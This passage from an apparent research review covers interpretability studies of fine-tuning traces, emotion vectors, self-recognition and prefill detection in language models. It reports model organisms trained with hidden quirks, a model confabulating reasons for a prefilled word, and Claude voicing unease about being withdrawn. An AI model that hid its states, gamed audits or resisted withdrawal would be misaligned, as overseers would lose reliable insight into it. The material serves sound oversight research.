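Laubrock then exchanged activations between the two versions at layer 16. Replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned version's left its score at 0.43, while replacing those for the question after the text lowered it to −0.42. At this layer, the change was therefore in how the model used the text to answer, although altering early layers could produce that change. Below layer 14, the activations for the text carried part of the change in Apertus but not in a second model, OLMo 2. Similarly, Gemma's adapters at layers 30 to 35 could change how later layers use a representation of distress without removing that representation. Exchanging activations between the original and fine-tuned Gemma could test this.

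When Soligo and colleagues prefilled the fine-tuned Gemma with highly frustrated replies, after cutting the last 200 tokens of each, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, fewer than for the original model. Yet its emotion scores had peaked at only 0.5 on replayed outbursts. Either a weak distress signal is enough to keep an outburst going, or the scores don't measure everything that drives it. There is therefore much stronger evidence that training made Gemma less likely to start an outburst than that it removed the internal state behind one.

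### Comparing activations on random web text

Gemma's emotion scores on outbursts could also be lower because training shifted its activations in the same way on every text, including recipes and news reports. Comparing each model with its own average on ordinary chats would remove such a shift. Soligo and colleagues do not specify whether they did this or used the original model's averages for both models.

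Fine-tuning can produce shifts of this kind, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses text that neither model wrote. They run the original and fine-tuned models over 10,000 samples of web text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. At each position j, they subtract one model's activation from the other's and average over the texts:

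δ_j = average of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the original model)

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The original model's activations are (2, 1) on one text and (−1, 4) on another, and the fine-tuned model's are (3, 1.2) and (0, 3.8). The differences are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which average to (1, 0). Averaging cancels the parts of the differences that vary between texts and leaves what fine-tuning added to both. The models also have little content to react to after so few tokens of random text.

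The researchers then turn this average difference into words with a technique called Patchscope. They give the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, and insert the difference at the last position. The model's prediction suggests which word the difference resembles. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations while it answers unrelated questions. One version of Qwen had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

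To test how informative the results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an interpretability agent, a copy of GPT-5 asked to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent received the Patchscope words and the steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts, but no hint about the topic. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents received only ordinary answers. A grader model, given the correct answer, scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details.

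The test covered 33 "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. They came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
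| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent thus learned more from the differences than from 50 prompts. Agents without the differences did well mainly on models that had learned to play a word-guessing game, because those models' replies openly revealed the game.

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, so the bias had been making them worse. For Gemma 3 1B, they became slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated directions had about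 the same effect.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. In some cases, especially with Llama, the mixed data also made the model learn the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

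The researchers therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with normal post-training. A method that easily detects the cat-loving model's fine-tuning may find nothing in a commercial assistant. Whether a trace is found also depends partly on the method. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the models' logits, found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture it tested. A crosscoder, which is a more complex tool, learns a dictionary of features from both models' activations and identifies those that only one model seems to use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some of these apparent differences come from training the dictionary, not from the models.

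Gemma's DPO training was narrow, since all 280 pairs of answers were about number puzzles. The two answers in each pair shared a topic and consistently differed only in tone, so if the training left a constant trace in Gemma's activations, it may be one of calmness. That would lower negative emotion scores even on neutral text. Subtracting the original Gemma's activations from the fine-tuned Gemma's on random web text would show whether this had happened.

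### Emotion vectors in Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final version on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. In one charged prompt, a user had stopped talking to most people and preferred the chatbot. In another, a user asked Claude how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service. Both versions processed the same text, a user's message followed by "Assistant:". The researchers took the activation at the colon, before either version had written a reply, so neither had to process the other's answer. They then calculated the activation's cosine similarity with each emotion vector.

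The model's emotion profiles before and after post-training were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. Post-training raised the scores for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered those for playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic and obstinate. The changes on neutral and charged prompts correlated at 0.90, but were somewhat larger on charged prompts. They were also larger in later layers, which fits the idea that the activation at the colon reflects the tone of the upcoming reply.

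A correlation of 0.90 is close to what a constant shift would produce. If post-training added the same vector to the activation at every colon, every prompt's emotion scores would change in much the same way. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a general move towards low-energy emotions than of a particular reaction to distressing subjects. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly describe the change as consistent and independent of context.

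The written replies suggest that the shift is related to emotional tone. When asked about its withdrawal from service, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, while the final model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". But Sofroniew and colleagues chose such examples partly because the emotion scores had changed a lot, so the examples do not show how closely scores and replies match in general.

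The comparison also depends on the vectors having the same meaning in both versions, which Sofroniew and colleagues state as an assumption. They did not build new vectors for the base model, and cite the similar profiles and earlier evidence from Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5's representations stayed stable during post-training. The assumption is harder to rely on at the position they chose, the colon after "Assistant". Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. On the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers, though the probes still partly worked. The colon is the same kind of position, although Laubrock studied smaller models and a different judgement.

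Building the vectors separately in each version would test the assumption. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) proposes this comparison for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B but does not carry it out. The choice of stories also matters. Anthropic built its vectors from stories that Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote, so they may partly reflect how that model writes about emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used a design that could help separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the model reading them. It extracted emotion vectors from two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using two sets of stories, one written by each model. In both models, it found a main axis that ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions.

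## One model reads text by several models: changes in entropy and internal representations

The comparisons of Gemma and Claude kept the text fixed and changed the model reading it. Researchers can also keep the reader fixed and change which model wrote the text. Any difference in the reader's activations then comes from the text, since the weights stay the same. But answers by different models also differ in content, length and style, so researchers need further checks to show that a difference in activations depends on whether the reader wrote the text.

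### Five models process each other's answers

In the experiment with 20 shared questions, Asvin G. and Lindsey used answers from five chat models: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Llama processed every answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and as plain text with no chat template. The researchers computed the entropy of Llama's prediction at each token and averaged it.

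Llama had its lowest entropy on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. Entropy was also lower when a text was placed in the assistant's turn, regardless of its source.

To test whether Llama's answers were simply more predictable for any model, the researchers had each of the five models process all the answers, placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been the easiest to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on those.

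Llama's base model did not show this pattern. Its entropy on the chat model's answers was close to its entropy on the other models' answers, and the format made only a modest difference. This shows that Llama's chat answers are not especially predictable to a closely related model. It doesn't show how a base model responds to its own writing, because the base model wrote none of these texts.

For the 70B models, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on their own text than on other models' text. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely options, so a model had roughly 10% to 33% fewer options on its own text. The paper's abstract describes on-policy entropy as three to four times lower than off-policy entropy. Both descriptions can be true if the entropies are small, since a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 nats is a fourfold reduction but a difference of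 only 0.3 nats.

The paper also reports a much larger contrast between Llama's median entropy on its own chat replies (0.02 nats) and on web text (1.74 nats). But the web text had no chat template and covered different subjects, so this comparison is weak evidence about authorship. The 20 shared questions are better evidence, although they are few and simple, and all five models are now old. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that they did not test agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of tool output and retrieved documents.

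### Model size, training stage and persona

The gap grew with model size. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested two or three chat models in each of four size classes, and compared each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the original five models' answers. At about 2 billion parameters there was no gap, and some models had slightly higher entropy on their own text.

Part of this trend may come from differences between the models that wrote the answers. The comparison answers always came from models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, even when the model processing them had only 2 billion. If small models write less predictable text, their entropy on their own answers will be higher for that reason alone. Having the small models process each other's answers would remove this problem.

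To see when the gap appears in training, the researchers used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages. The developers trained the base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Each version processed its own answers and those of the five original models.

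| Version | Entropy on its own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text, in the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower | Lower, with a clearly wider gap |

This addresses a weakness in the Llama experiment, since the base OLMo processed its own text and still showed no gap. The SFT version is the most informative. The same answers had relatively low entropy in the assistant's turn and relatively high entropy elsewhere, so the model's response to its own style depended on where the text appeared. The gap also appeared before the model had trained on its own output, since SFT and DPO both use text prepared in advance. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and cannot fully explain it.

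As in the earlier fine-tuning example, each stage changed both the reading model and the answers that counted as its own. Having all four versions read the final version's answers would show how much of the change comes from the reading model.

The gap remained when the models adopted other voices. When the researchers told all five models to act as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate answers, and the same happened when they were told to act as a scientist. In the test of Llama's eight personas described earlier, entropy was lowest when the default assistant processed its own text. Matching personas had a much weaker effect in the base model.

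A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), tracks the effect of a mismatched persona token by token. G. asked Llama what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, under prompts that made it a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then replayed each reply under both its original prompt and a helpful-assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt. By token 80 the two averages were much closer, and G. suggests the model had by then inferred the role from the text.

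The measurements have a flaw, though. The first token had a surprise of 15 to 22 nats even under the prompt that had produced it. Equal probability across Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8 nats, so Llama is very unlikely to have sampled these tokens in that context. A formatting difference between generation and replay is a more likely cause of the high values. G. also plotted running averages from the first token on, which makes early gaps shrink automatically. A difference of 5 nats at the first token alone adds 0.25 nats to an average over 20 tokens, but only 0.06 over 80. Plotting surprise at each position would show more clearly how fast the model adapts. That speed matters because many prefills are short. If adaptation takes several dozen tokens, a 25-word prefill ends while the mismatch is still large.

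### Finding entropy and surprise in activations

Besides the entropy gap in Llama's predictions, Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for differences in how Llama represents entropy and surprise internally. To find the representation of surprise, they recorded Llama's activation at each token and that token's surprise. They then sorted the activations into bins by surprise and averaged each bin to get what they call a centroid. They did the same for the entropy of the next prediction and for running averages of entropy.

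In each case, the centroids formed a smooth curve through activation space from low values to high ones. The researchers used two measures to test whether the curve for the model's own text matched the curve for other text. They first subtracted each curve's average so that a constant shift would not count as a difference.

The researchers took centroids with the same surprise or entropy from both curves and computed their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions usually have a cosine close to 0.

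Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares shapes and ignores rotation. For each curve, it takes the dot product of every pair of centroids, which gives a table of how the points lie relative to each other. It then computes the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Here K_ij is the dot product of centroids i and j on one curve, and L_ij is the same for the other. Suppose that there are only three bins and that each activation has two numbers:

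| Surprise | Centroid on own text | Centroid on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Medium | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| High | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

At each level the cosine is 0, because one curve runs horizontally and the other vertically. But the dot products between centroids are the same within each curve (for example, low and medium give 2), so CKA is 1. The model represents surprise with the same spacing for both texts, but in a different direction. A probe that reads the horizontal axis would work perfectly on the model's own text and give every centroid from the other text a score of 0.

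A high CKA is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two fairly straight curves that run from low to high will have similar tables. For example, if the second curve had evenly spaced centroids at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), CKA would still be 0.89.

### The same conversation with Qwen's replies

Asvin G. and Lindsey first compared the base model on web text with the chat model on its own replies. The average cosine was close to zero in all 80 layers. This comparison changed the model, the format, the kind of text and its author at once, so any of these could have caused the rotation.

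They therefore ran a control that changed only the replies. The chat version of Llama processed conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's replies written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The two sets of directions were nearly as orthogonal as in the first comparison. The researchers conclude that the directions depend mainly on whether the text is on-policy. They give no figures for this result.

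An appendix gives detailed figures for layer 21, but for comparisons with web text:

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on web text, chat model on web text | Model | Cosine 0.33 to 0.74, except 0.07 for one of eight quantities |
| Base model on web text, chat model on its own replies | Model, format, kind of text, author | Cosine −0.06 to −0.38 |
| Chat model on its own replies, chat model on Qwen's replies | Replies in the assistant's turn | Nearly as orthogonal as in the first comparison; no figures |

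In the top row, two different models gave partly aligned curves on the same kind of text, so the method can detect alignment, and noise in the centroids probably doesn't fully explain the low values elsewhere. The row also shows that post-training left most of these directions roughly in place for web text. But only the bottom row tests borrowed replies in a chat, as in a prefill.

The evidence on shape is less consistent. The main text reports CKA values of 0.2 to 0.5 between the base model reading web text and the chat model reading its own replies. The appendix reports values of at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, and 0.16 and 0.23 for the other two. The evidence that the directions changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shapes survived.

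Even the control with Qwen's replies doesn't show why the directions changed. Llama had no information about authorship beyond the wording, which differed between the two sets of replies. In Llama's own replies, the few high-entropy positions might mostly come at the starts of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable, while in Qwen's they might come after odd word choices. Averaging the activations in a high-entropy bin would then capture this difference in context, and the centroids would point in different directions even if Llama represented entropy itself the same way in both sets.

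Using the same tokens in both conditions would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could replay Llama's replies after the prompt that produced them and again after a different prompt, as Nadaf did to isolate the effect of a system prompt. The same replies would then be on-policy in one case and off-policy in the other. A change in direction could not come from different words, although the same words might still fall into different bins. Comparing the curves from two random halves of Llama's own replies would also show how high the cosine gets when nothing has changed.

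Qwen-2.5-3B is much smaller than Llama 70B, so its replies may differ in quality as well as in wording. The researchers did not report the control for a writer of similar size to Llama, or for any other reader. If Qwen-72B's replies produced a smaller rotation than Qwen-3B's, that would suggest that the directions depend on how far the text is from what Llama would write.

The rotation result also covers only entropy and surprise. Both are closely tied to how well a text fits the reader's predictions, so they are probably among the representations most sensitive to borrowed text. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether directions for distress or deception rotate as well, which matters to anyone who trains a probe on one kind of text and uses it on another.

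### Whether low surprise explains the entropy gap

Asvin G. and Lindsey call the entropy gap a form of implicit recognition. A simpler explanation is that a model's entropy is higher after tokens to which it gave a low probability. A model's own text contains few such tokens, so its entropy would stay low even if the model did not represent who wrote the text.

Even a base model's entropy can fall over the course of its own text just because of the sampling temperature. When the researchers let the base Llama continue web text at a low temperature, its entropy fell as the text went on. At temperature 1 it stayed about level, and at a high temperature it rose.

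To measure the effect of a single token, the researchers gave Llama a fixed context with entropy H. They appended one token with surprise S, chosen from anywhere between the most likely and the quite unlikely, and recorded the new entropy. The relative change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a measures how strongly the model's entropy responds when a token is more or less surprising than expected. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. For illustration, suppose H = 0.5, S = 1.5 and the slope is an invented 0.1. The token's excess surprise, S − H = 1, is twice the entropy, so with β = 0 the entropy rises by 20%, to 0.6. With β = −0.3, it falls by 10%, to 0.45.

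The slope was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a chat. The intercept was close to zero in both web-text conditions but strongly negative in the chat. So post-training added a fall in entropy that occurs in chats even after an ordinary token, but did not make the model much more sensitive to surprise.

The researchers took the chat measurements only at the start of the assistant's reply. This position is unusual because the first word often determines how the answer will be organised, which may be why entropy drops after it. The web-text contexts had no equivalent position. Measurements in the middle of replies would show whether the drop continues.

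The surprise account fits most of the results from the five models. Llama assigns low probability to more words in Qwen's answer than in its own, so Qwen's answer should raise Llama's entropy, and the same should hold for every other pair. There is no particular reason for the chat model's answers to be less surprising to the base Llama than the others, so the base Llama should show no gap. Steering Llama's activations along the surprise direction also changed its entropy, which gives the account causal support. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that surprise explains part of the gap and leave the rest of the mechanism open.

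A more direct test would be to select passages by Qwen that are as predictable to Llama as its own answers, then compare Llama's entropy at the end of each. If the gap disappeared, authorship would have no effect on entropy beyond that of predictability, but if it remained, Llama would have to be using something else in the wording.

### Perplexity and recognising one's own text

Other researchers have asked whether low surprise explains why models sometimes favour or identify their own writing. They usually measure perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

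The case for perplexity comes from studies in which models judge other models' answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models choose between pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Most of the models whose perplexity they could compute favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, whether one of the answers was their own made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that models prefer their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, which showed the strongest preference for its own answers, because they could not compute its perplexity.

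More recent results suggest that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check answers against pass-or-fail criteria. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They then grouped the answers by the judge's perplexity. If low perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among low-perplexity answers.

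In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding test, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on a test of following instructions, where the interval included 1. Self-preference therefore remained clearly on the coding test and barely on the medical conversations, but not on the instruction-following test. The ratios for less predictable answers are too uncertain to use; one was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

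Self-preference is also an indirect sign of recognition. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve a wrong answer from any model, including itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared judges' votes for their own answers with their votes for another model's answers on problems the judges couldn't solve. In this comparison, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant.

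Asking a model directly whether it wrote a text avoids this problem. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model two texts and asked which one it had written. In one dataset, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right 99% of the time. Yet the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers was −0.04, and it never exceeded 0.16 for any dataset or writer.

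After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing to some extent, but it mostly lost the ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. Part of what looks like self-recognition can therefore be a response to length.

A model's activations may contain information that it does not use in its answers. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four models write one- or two-sentence summaries of news articles. They replayed these summaries and human ones through the same models, averaged the activations over the tokens, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. They compared the classifier with perplexity using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen summary by the model ranks above a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50%.

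| Model | Perplexity, with the article | Perplexity, summary alone | Activations, summary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.7% | 32.3% | 99.99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 47.9% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97.1% | 52.3% | 98.6% |

With the article in context, perplexity separated the groups almost perfectly. Without it, perplexity did no better than guessing, because the names and events in a summary are hard to predict whoever wrote it. For Ministral, it did worse than guessing because the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity. The activations still separated the groups. They therefore contain a lot of information about a text that perplexity doesn't capture.

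However, the classifier had mostly learned to separate machine writing from human writing, rather than to recognize the model's own. Ardoin and colleagues kept the Llama-3.1-8B reader and classifier fixed and gave them summaries by other models. Accuracy was 98.0% on Llama-3.1-8B's own summaries and 98.7% on Ministral's. The classifier for Ministral was more specific, with an accuracy of 99.9% on Ministral's summaries and 77% to 81% on those by Llama models. Having several models answer the same questions makes it possible to check whether a classifier recognizes one model's writing or machine writing in general, which comparing a model's own text only with human text can't show.

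Low surprise alone does not make Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claim a text as its own. A model can predict a passage from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence with great confidence because it has memorised it. When G. showed Llama such passages and asked whether it or someone else was the author, the probability of the answer "Me" was close to zero, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries. Llama may have rejected the passages because it knows who wrote them, since G. found that it is good at identifying well-known human authors.

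Surprise still matters when the texts have no famous author. G. had Llama write summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, then asked the default assistant whether it had written them. For each persona, G. subtracted the model's entropy under that persona's prompt from its entropy under the assistant's prompt, on the same text. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant said yes, with a correlation of −0.81. The difference works like a likelihood ratio between two writers. A summary in pirate language, for example, is hard to predict under the assistant's prompt and easy under the pirate's, which suggests that the pirate wrote it.

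Larger and newer models are not necessarily better at naming a text's author when asked. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write short texts and then pick the author of each from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. Nearly all their answers named a GPT or Claude model, apparently because they associated good writing with those families. Several models almost never named themselves.

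Bai and colleagues did not measure entropy, so their models could still have predicted their own text more confidently than other models' text. Llama's judgements about whether its answer was prefilled also rely on a different mechanism from the one linking surprise to entropy. So if a model fails to recognise borrowed text when asked, that is not evidence that the text has no effect on its predictions and activations.

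## Experiments that alter activations: how a model tells its own text from a prefill

Most results so far come from reading activations, and a model may not use everything a probe can find there. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the rest of the model multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0. A probe that reads the second number could be perfectly accurate, yet changing that number would never alter the output.

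Laubrock found a real case of this with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training. But when Laubrock asked the models whether a statement was true, the answers of several base models did not reflect this separation. Post-training corrected those answers, a change that the probes alone would not have shown.

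Steering tests whether a change along a direction is enough to alter the output, and removing the direction tests whether the output depends on it. Researchers can also replace the activations, or the cached keys and values, at chosen positions with those from another run, which tests the combined effect of everything stored there.

### Surprise changes how confident a model is

Asvin G. and Lindsey appended 20 tokens of different likelihood to each of 20 chat prompts and 50 passages of web text, then fitted the relation ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β to Llama's entropy. The slope a was similar in both settings, but the intercept β was strongly negative only in chats.

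For borrowed text, the slope matters more than the intercept because it makes entropy differ between another model's words and Llama's own. The intercept is the same whichever token comes next, so it lowers entropy after both. In the earlier example of a writer that preferred "teaching", the reader's average surprise was 1.97 nats and its entropy was 0.80, so the relative excess surprise was 1.46. With an invented slope of 0.1, a typical borrowed token would raise the reader's entropy by 15%, apart from the intercept. The reader's own tokens would have no such effect on average.

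This experiment shows that the choice of token affects entropy, but it doesn't isolate surprise, because different tokens also have different meanings. In one chat context, the candidates included "were", "lived" and "built", and one of these may leave more ways to continue the sentence than the others.

Steering avoids this problem because the text stays the same. Asvin G. and Lindsey moved Llama's activations towards the centroids they had found for different levels of surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. The reduction is more informative because almost any disruptive vector might make a model less certain, while it is harder to make a model more certain by accident.

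They also steered Llama towards centroids for the entropy of its next prediction. If Llama used this representation to set its confidence, steering towards a centroid 0.5 nats higher should raise the output entropy by about 0.5 nats, a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.011 in chats and 0.035 on web text, so the same steering would raise it by less than 0.02 nats.

| | Steering along surprise | Steering along entropy |
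|---|---|---|
| Layers steered, of 80 | 0–39 | 4–20 |
| Distance moved towards the target centroid | Half the distance from the average | 1.5 times the distance from the average |
| Effect on output entropy | Roughly as large as the range of the centroids | At most 0.06 nats over a range of 0.93 |

Surprise and entropy both form smooth curves in Llama's activations, but only steering surprise had a substantial effect. The comparison is weaker because the two experiments steered different layers. The entropy experiment stopped at layer 20, and the entropy representation might have an effect in later layers. Still, the result is not very strange, because a model can be uncertain without using a record of its own uncertainty.

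### Prefills that depart from the planned topic

Surprise measures each token against the prediction made just before it. A chat model might also make predictions about its answer as a whole. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The other pairs concerned sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

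The researchers first sampled 50 answers to each open prompt from the chat and base versions of Llama. In all eight cases, the chat model's answers covered fewer topics and repeated the most common one more often. The researchers conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. Repetition alone doesn't prove this, because the model could also repeat a topic if it selected it only on reaching the word that names it.

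The researchers then took the first few tokens of the chat model's own answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after either prompt. These words are on-policy after "Describe haggis" but off-policy after "Think of a food", where Llama might have written about something else. The model continued each prefill ten times, and they averaged its entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

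In the chat model, entropy was higher after the open prompt in every domain. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the figure, section heading and abstract all match the direction given here.) The base model showed the opposite pattern. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that for the base model, a prefilled topic mainly narrows a wide choice.

Since Llama had written the prefills itself, the result can't come from another model's style. A prefill can therefore disturb a model by moving the answer in a direction the model would not have taken on its own. But the prompts also differ, and a request to describe haggis may give more guidance for the rest of the answer. A useful control would let Llama answer the open prompt freely and compare its entropy with that after the unplanned topic.

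### Replacing the cached question

The researchers used the same prompts to investigate how Llama decides whether its answer began with a prefill. In a system prompt, they told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling, and end with a verdict.

Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the cached keys and values for the user's question, "Think of a food", with those from the other prompt in the pair, "Describe haggis". The two prompts had the same number of tokens, so each cached entry had a counterpart. The visible text did not change, but when later tokens attended to the question, they received information computed from "Describe haggis".

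| Llama's answer to the open prompt | Verdict with the original cache | Verdict with the specific prompt's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely, on a topic of its choice | Not prefilled | Prefilled, in all 8 domains for at least one starting point of the replacement |
| Begun with a prefill on the specific topic | Prefilled, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 | Probability below 0.01 in 4 of 5 domains, and 0.16 for chemical elements |

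For the second row, the researchers chose only the five domains in which short prefills reliably led to detection. In the first row, replacing the cache from the first generated token worked in only five of the eight domains. Starting the replacement later could be more effective because by then the model has written about its own topic, so the new cache can no longer change the answer to match.

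Replacement worked even when it began after the answer was complete, as Llama was starting its analysis. Replacement this late left the answer's own activations unchanged. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama does not compare its answer with information stored at the question's tokens until it is about to give a verdict.

They describe the stored information as the model's intention, but a simpler explanation also fits the experiment. With the replaced cache, Llama has in effect received the request "Describe haggis". An answer about pizza is then off topic, which would look suspicious even to a reader with no access to Llama's intentions, while an answer about haggis fits the request. This explains the original detections less well, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". Llama may have flagged that answer because it had planned another topic, or because "Haggis is" is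 an odd way to begin a reply to that request.

The model's own explanation is unreliable evidence of how it detects a prefill. In one transcript about colours, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The system prompt had told it to look for changes of style, so it may have given this reason to fit the instructions.

### Verdicts that do not depend on surprise

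A prefill on an unplanned topic is also surprising, so Llama's verdict might depend on the same surprise directions that affect its entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by splitting up the effect of the cache replacement. At each layer, they computed the output of attention with the original cache and with the new one, and subtracted one from the other. They then divided the difference v into two parts:

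v = v_surprise + v_rest

v_surprise is the part in the space spanned by all the entropy and surprise centroids, and v_rest is orthogonal to that space. Adding only v_surprise to the model's activations did not change the verdict, but adding only v_rest changed it as much as the full replacement did.

The late replacement supports the same conclusion. By that time Llama had already processed its whole answer, so everything it had stored about how surprising each word was stayed the same, but its verdict changed from "prefilled" to "not prefilled". High surprise in the answer is therefore not enough to make the model report a prefill. Surprise could still contribute to the verdict in ordinary conversations, since the experiment traced only the effect of changing the question.

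So prefilled text can affect a model in at least two separate ways. Its surprising words raise entropy as the model processes them, whether or not anyone asks about a prefill. If someone does ask, the model then compares the answer with the stored question.

### When Claude disowns a word

Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the stored question along with any intention the model had. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a separate study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) kept the question and tried to change only the intention.

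Lindsey gave Claude a short sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically replied that it was an accident. A single word has almost no style, so Claude must have responded to the mismatch between the word and the context rather than recognised another writer's voice.

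Lindsey then ran the conversation again and steered Claude towards the concept of bread while it processed the sentence that came before the prefilled word. To get the steering vector, Lindsey recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. With this vector added, Claude often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

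Several controls make the result more convincing:

- Adding the vector for a different, random word did not have the same effect, so the intervention had to match the prefill.
- Adding the matching vector only after the prefill, while Claude processed the question about it, also failed.
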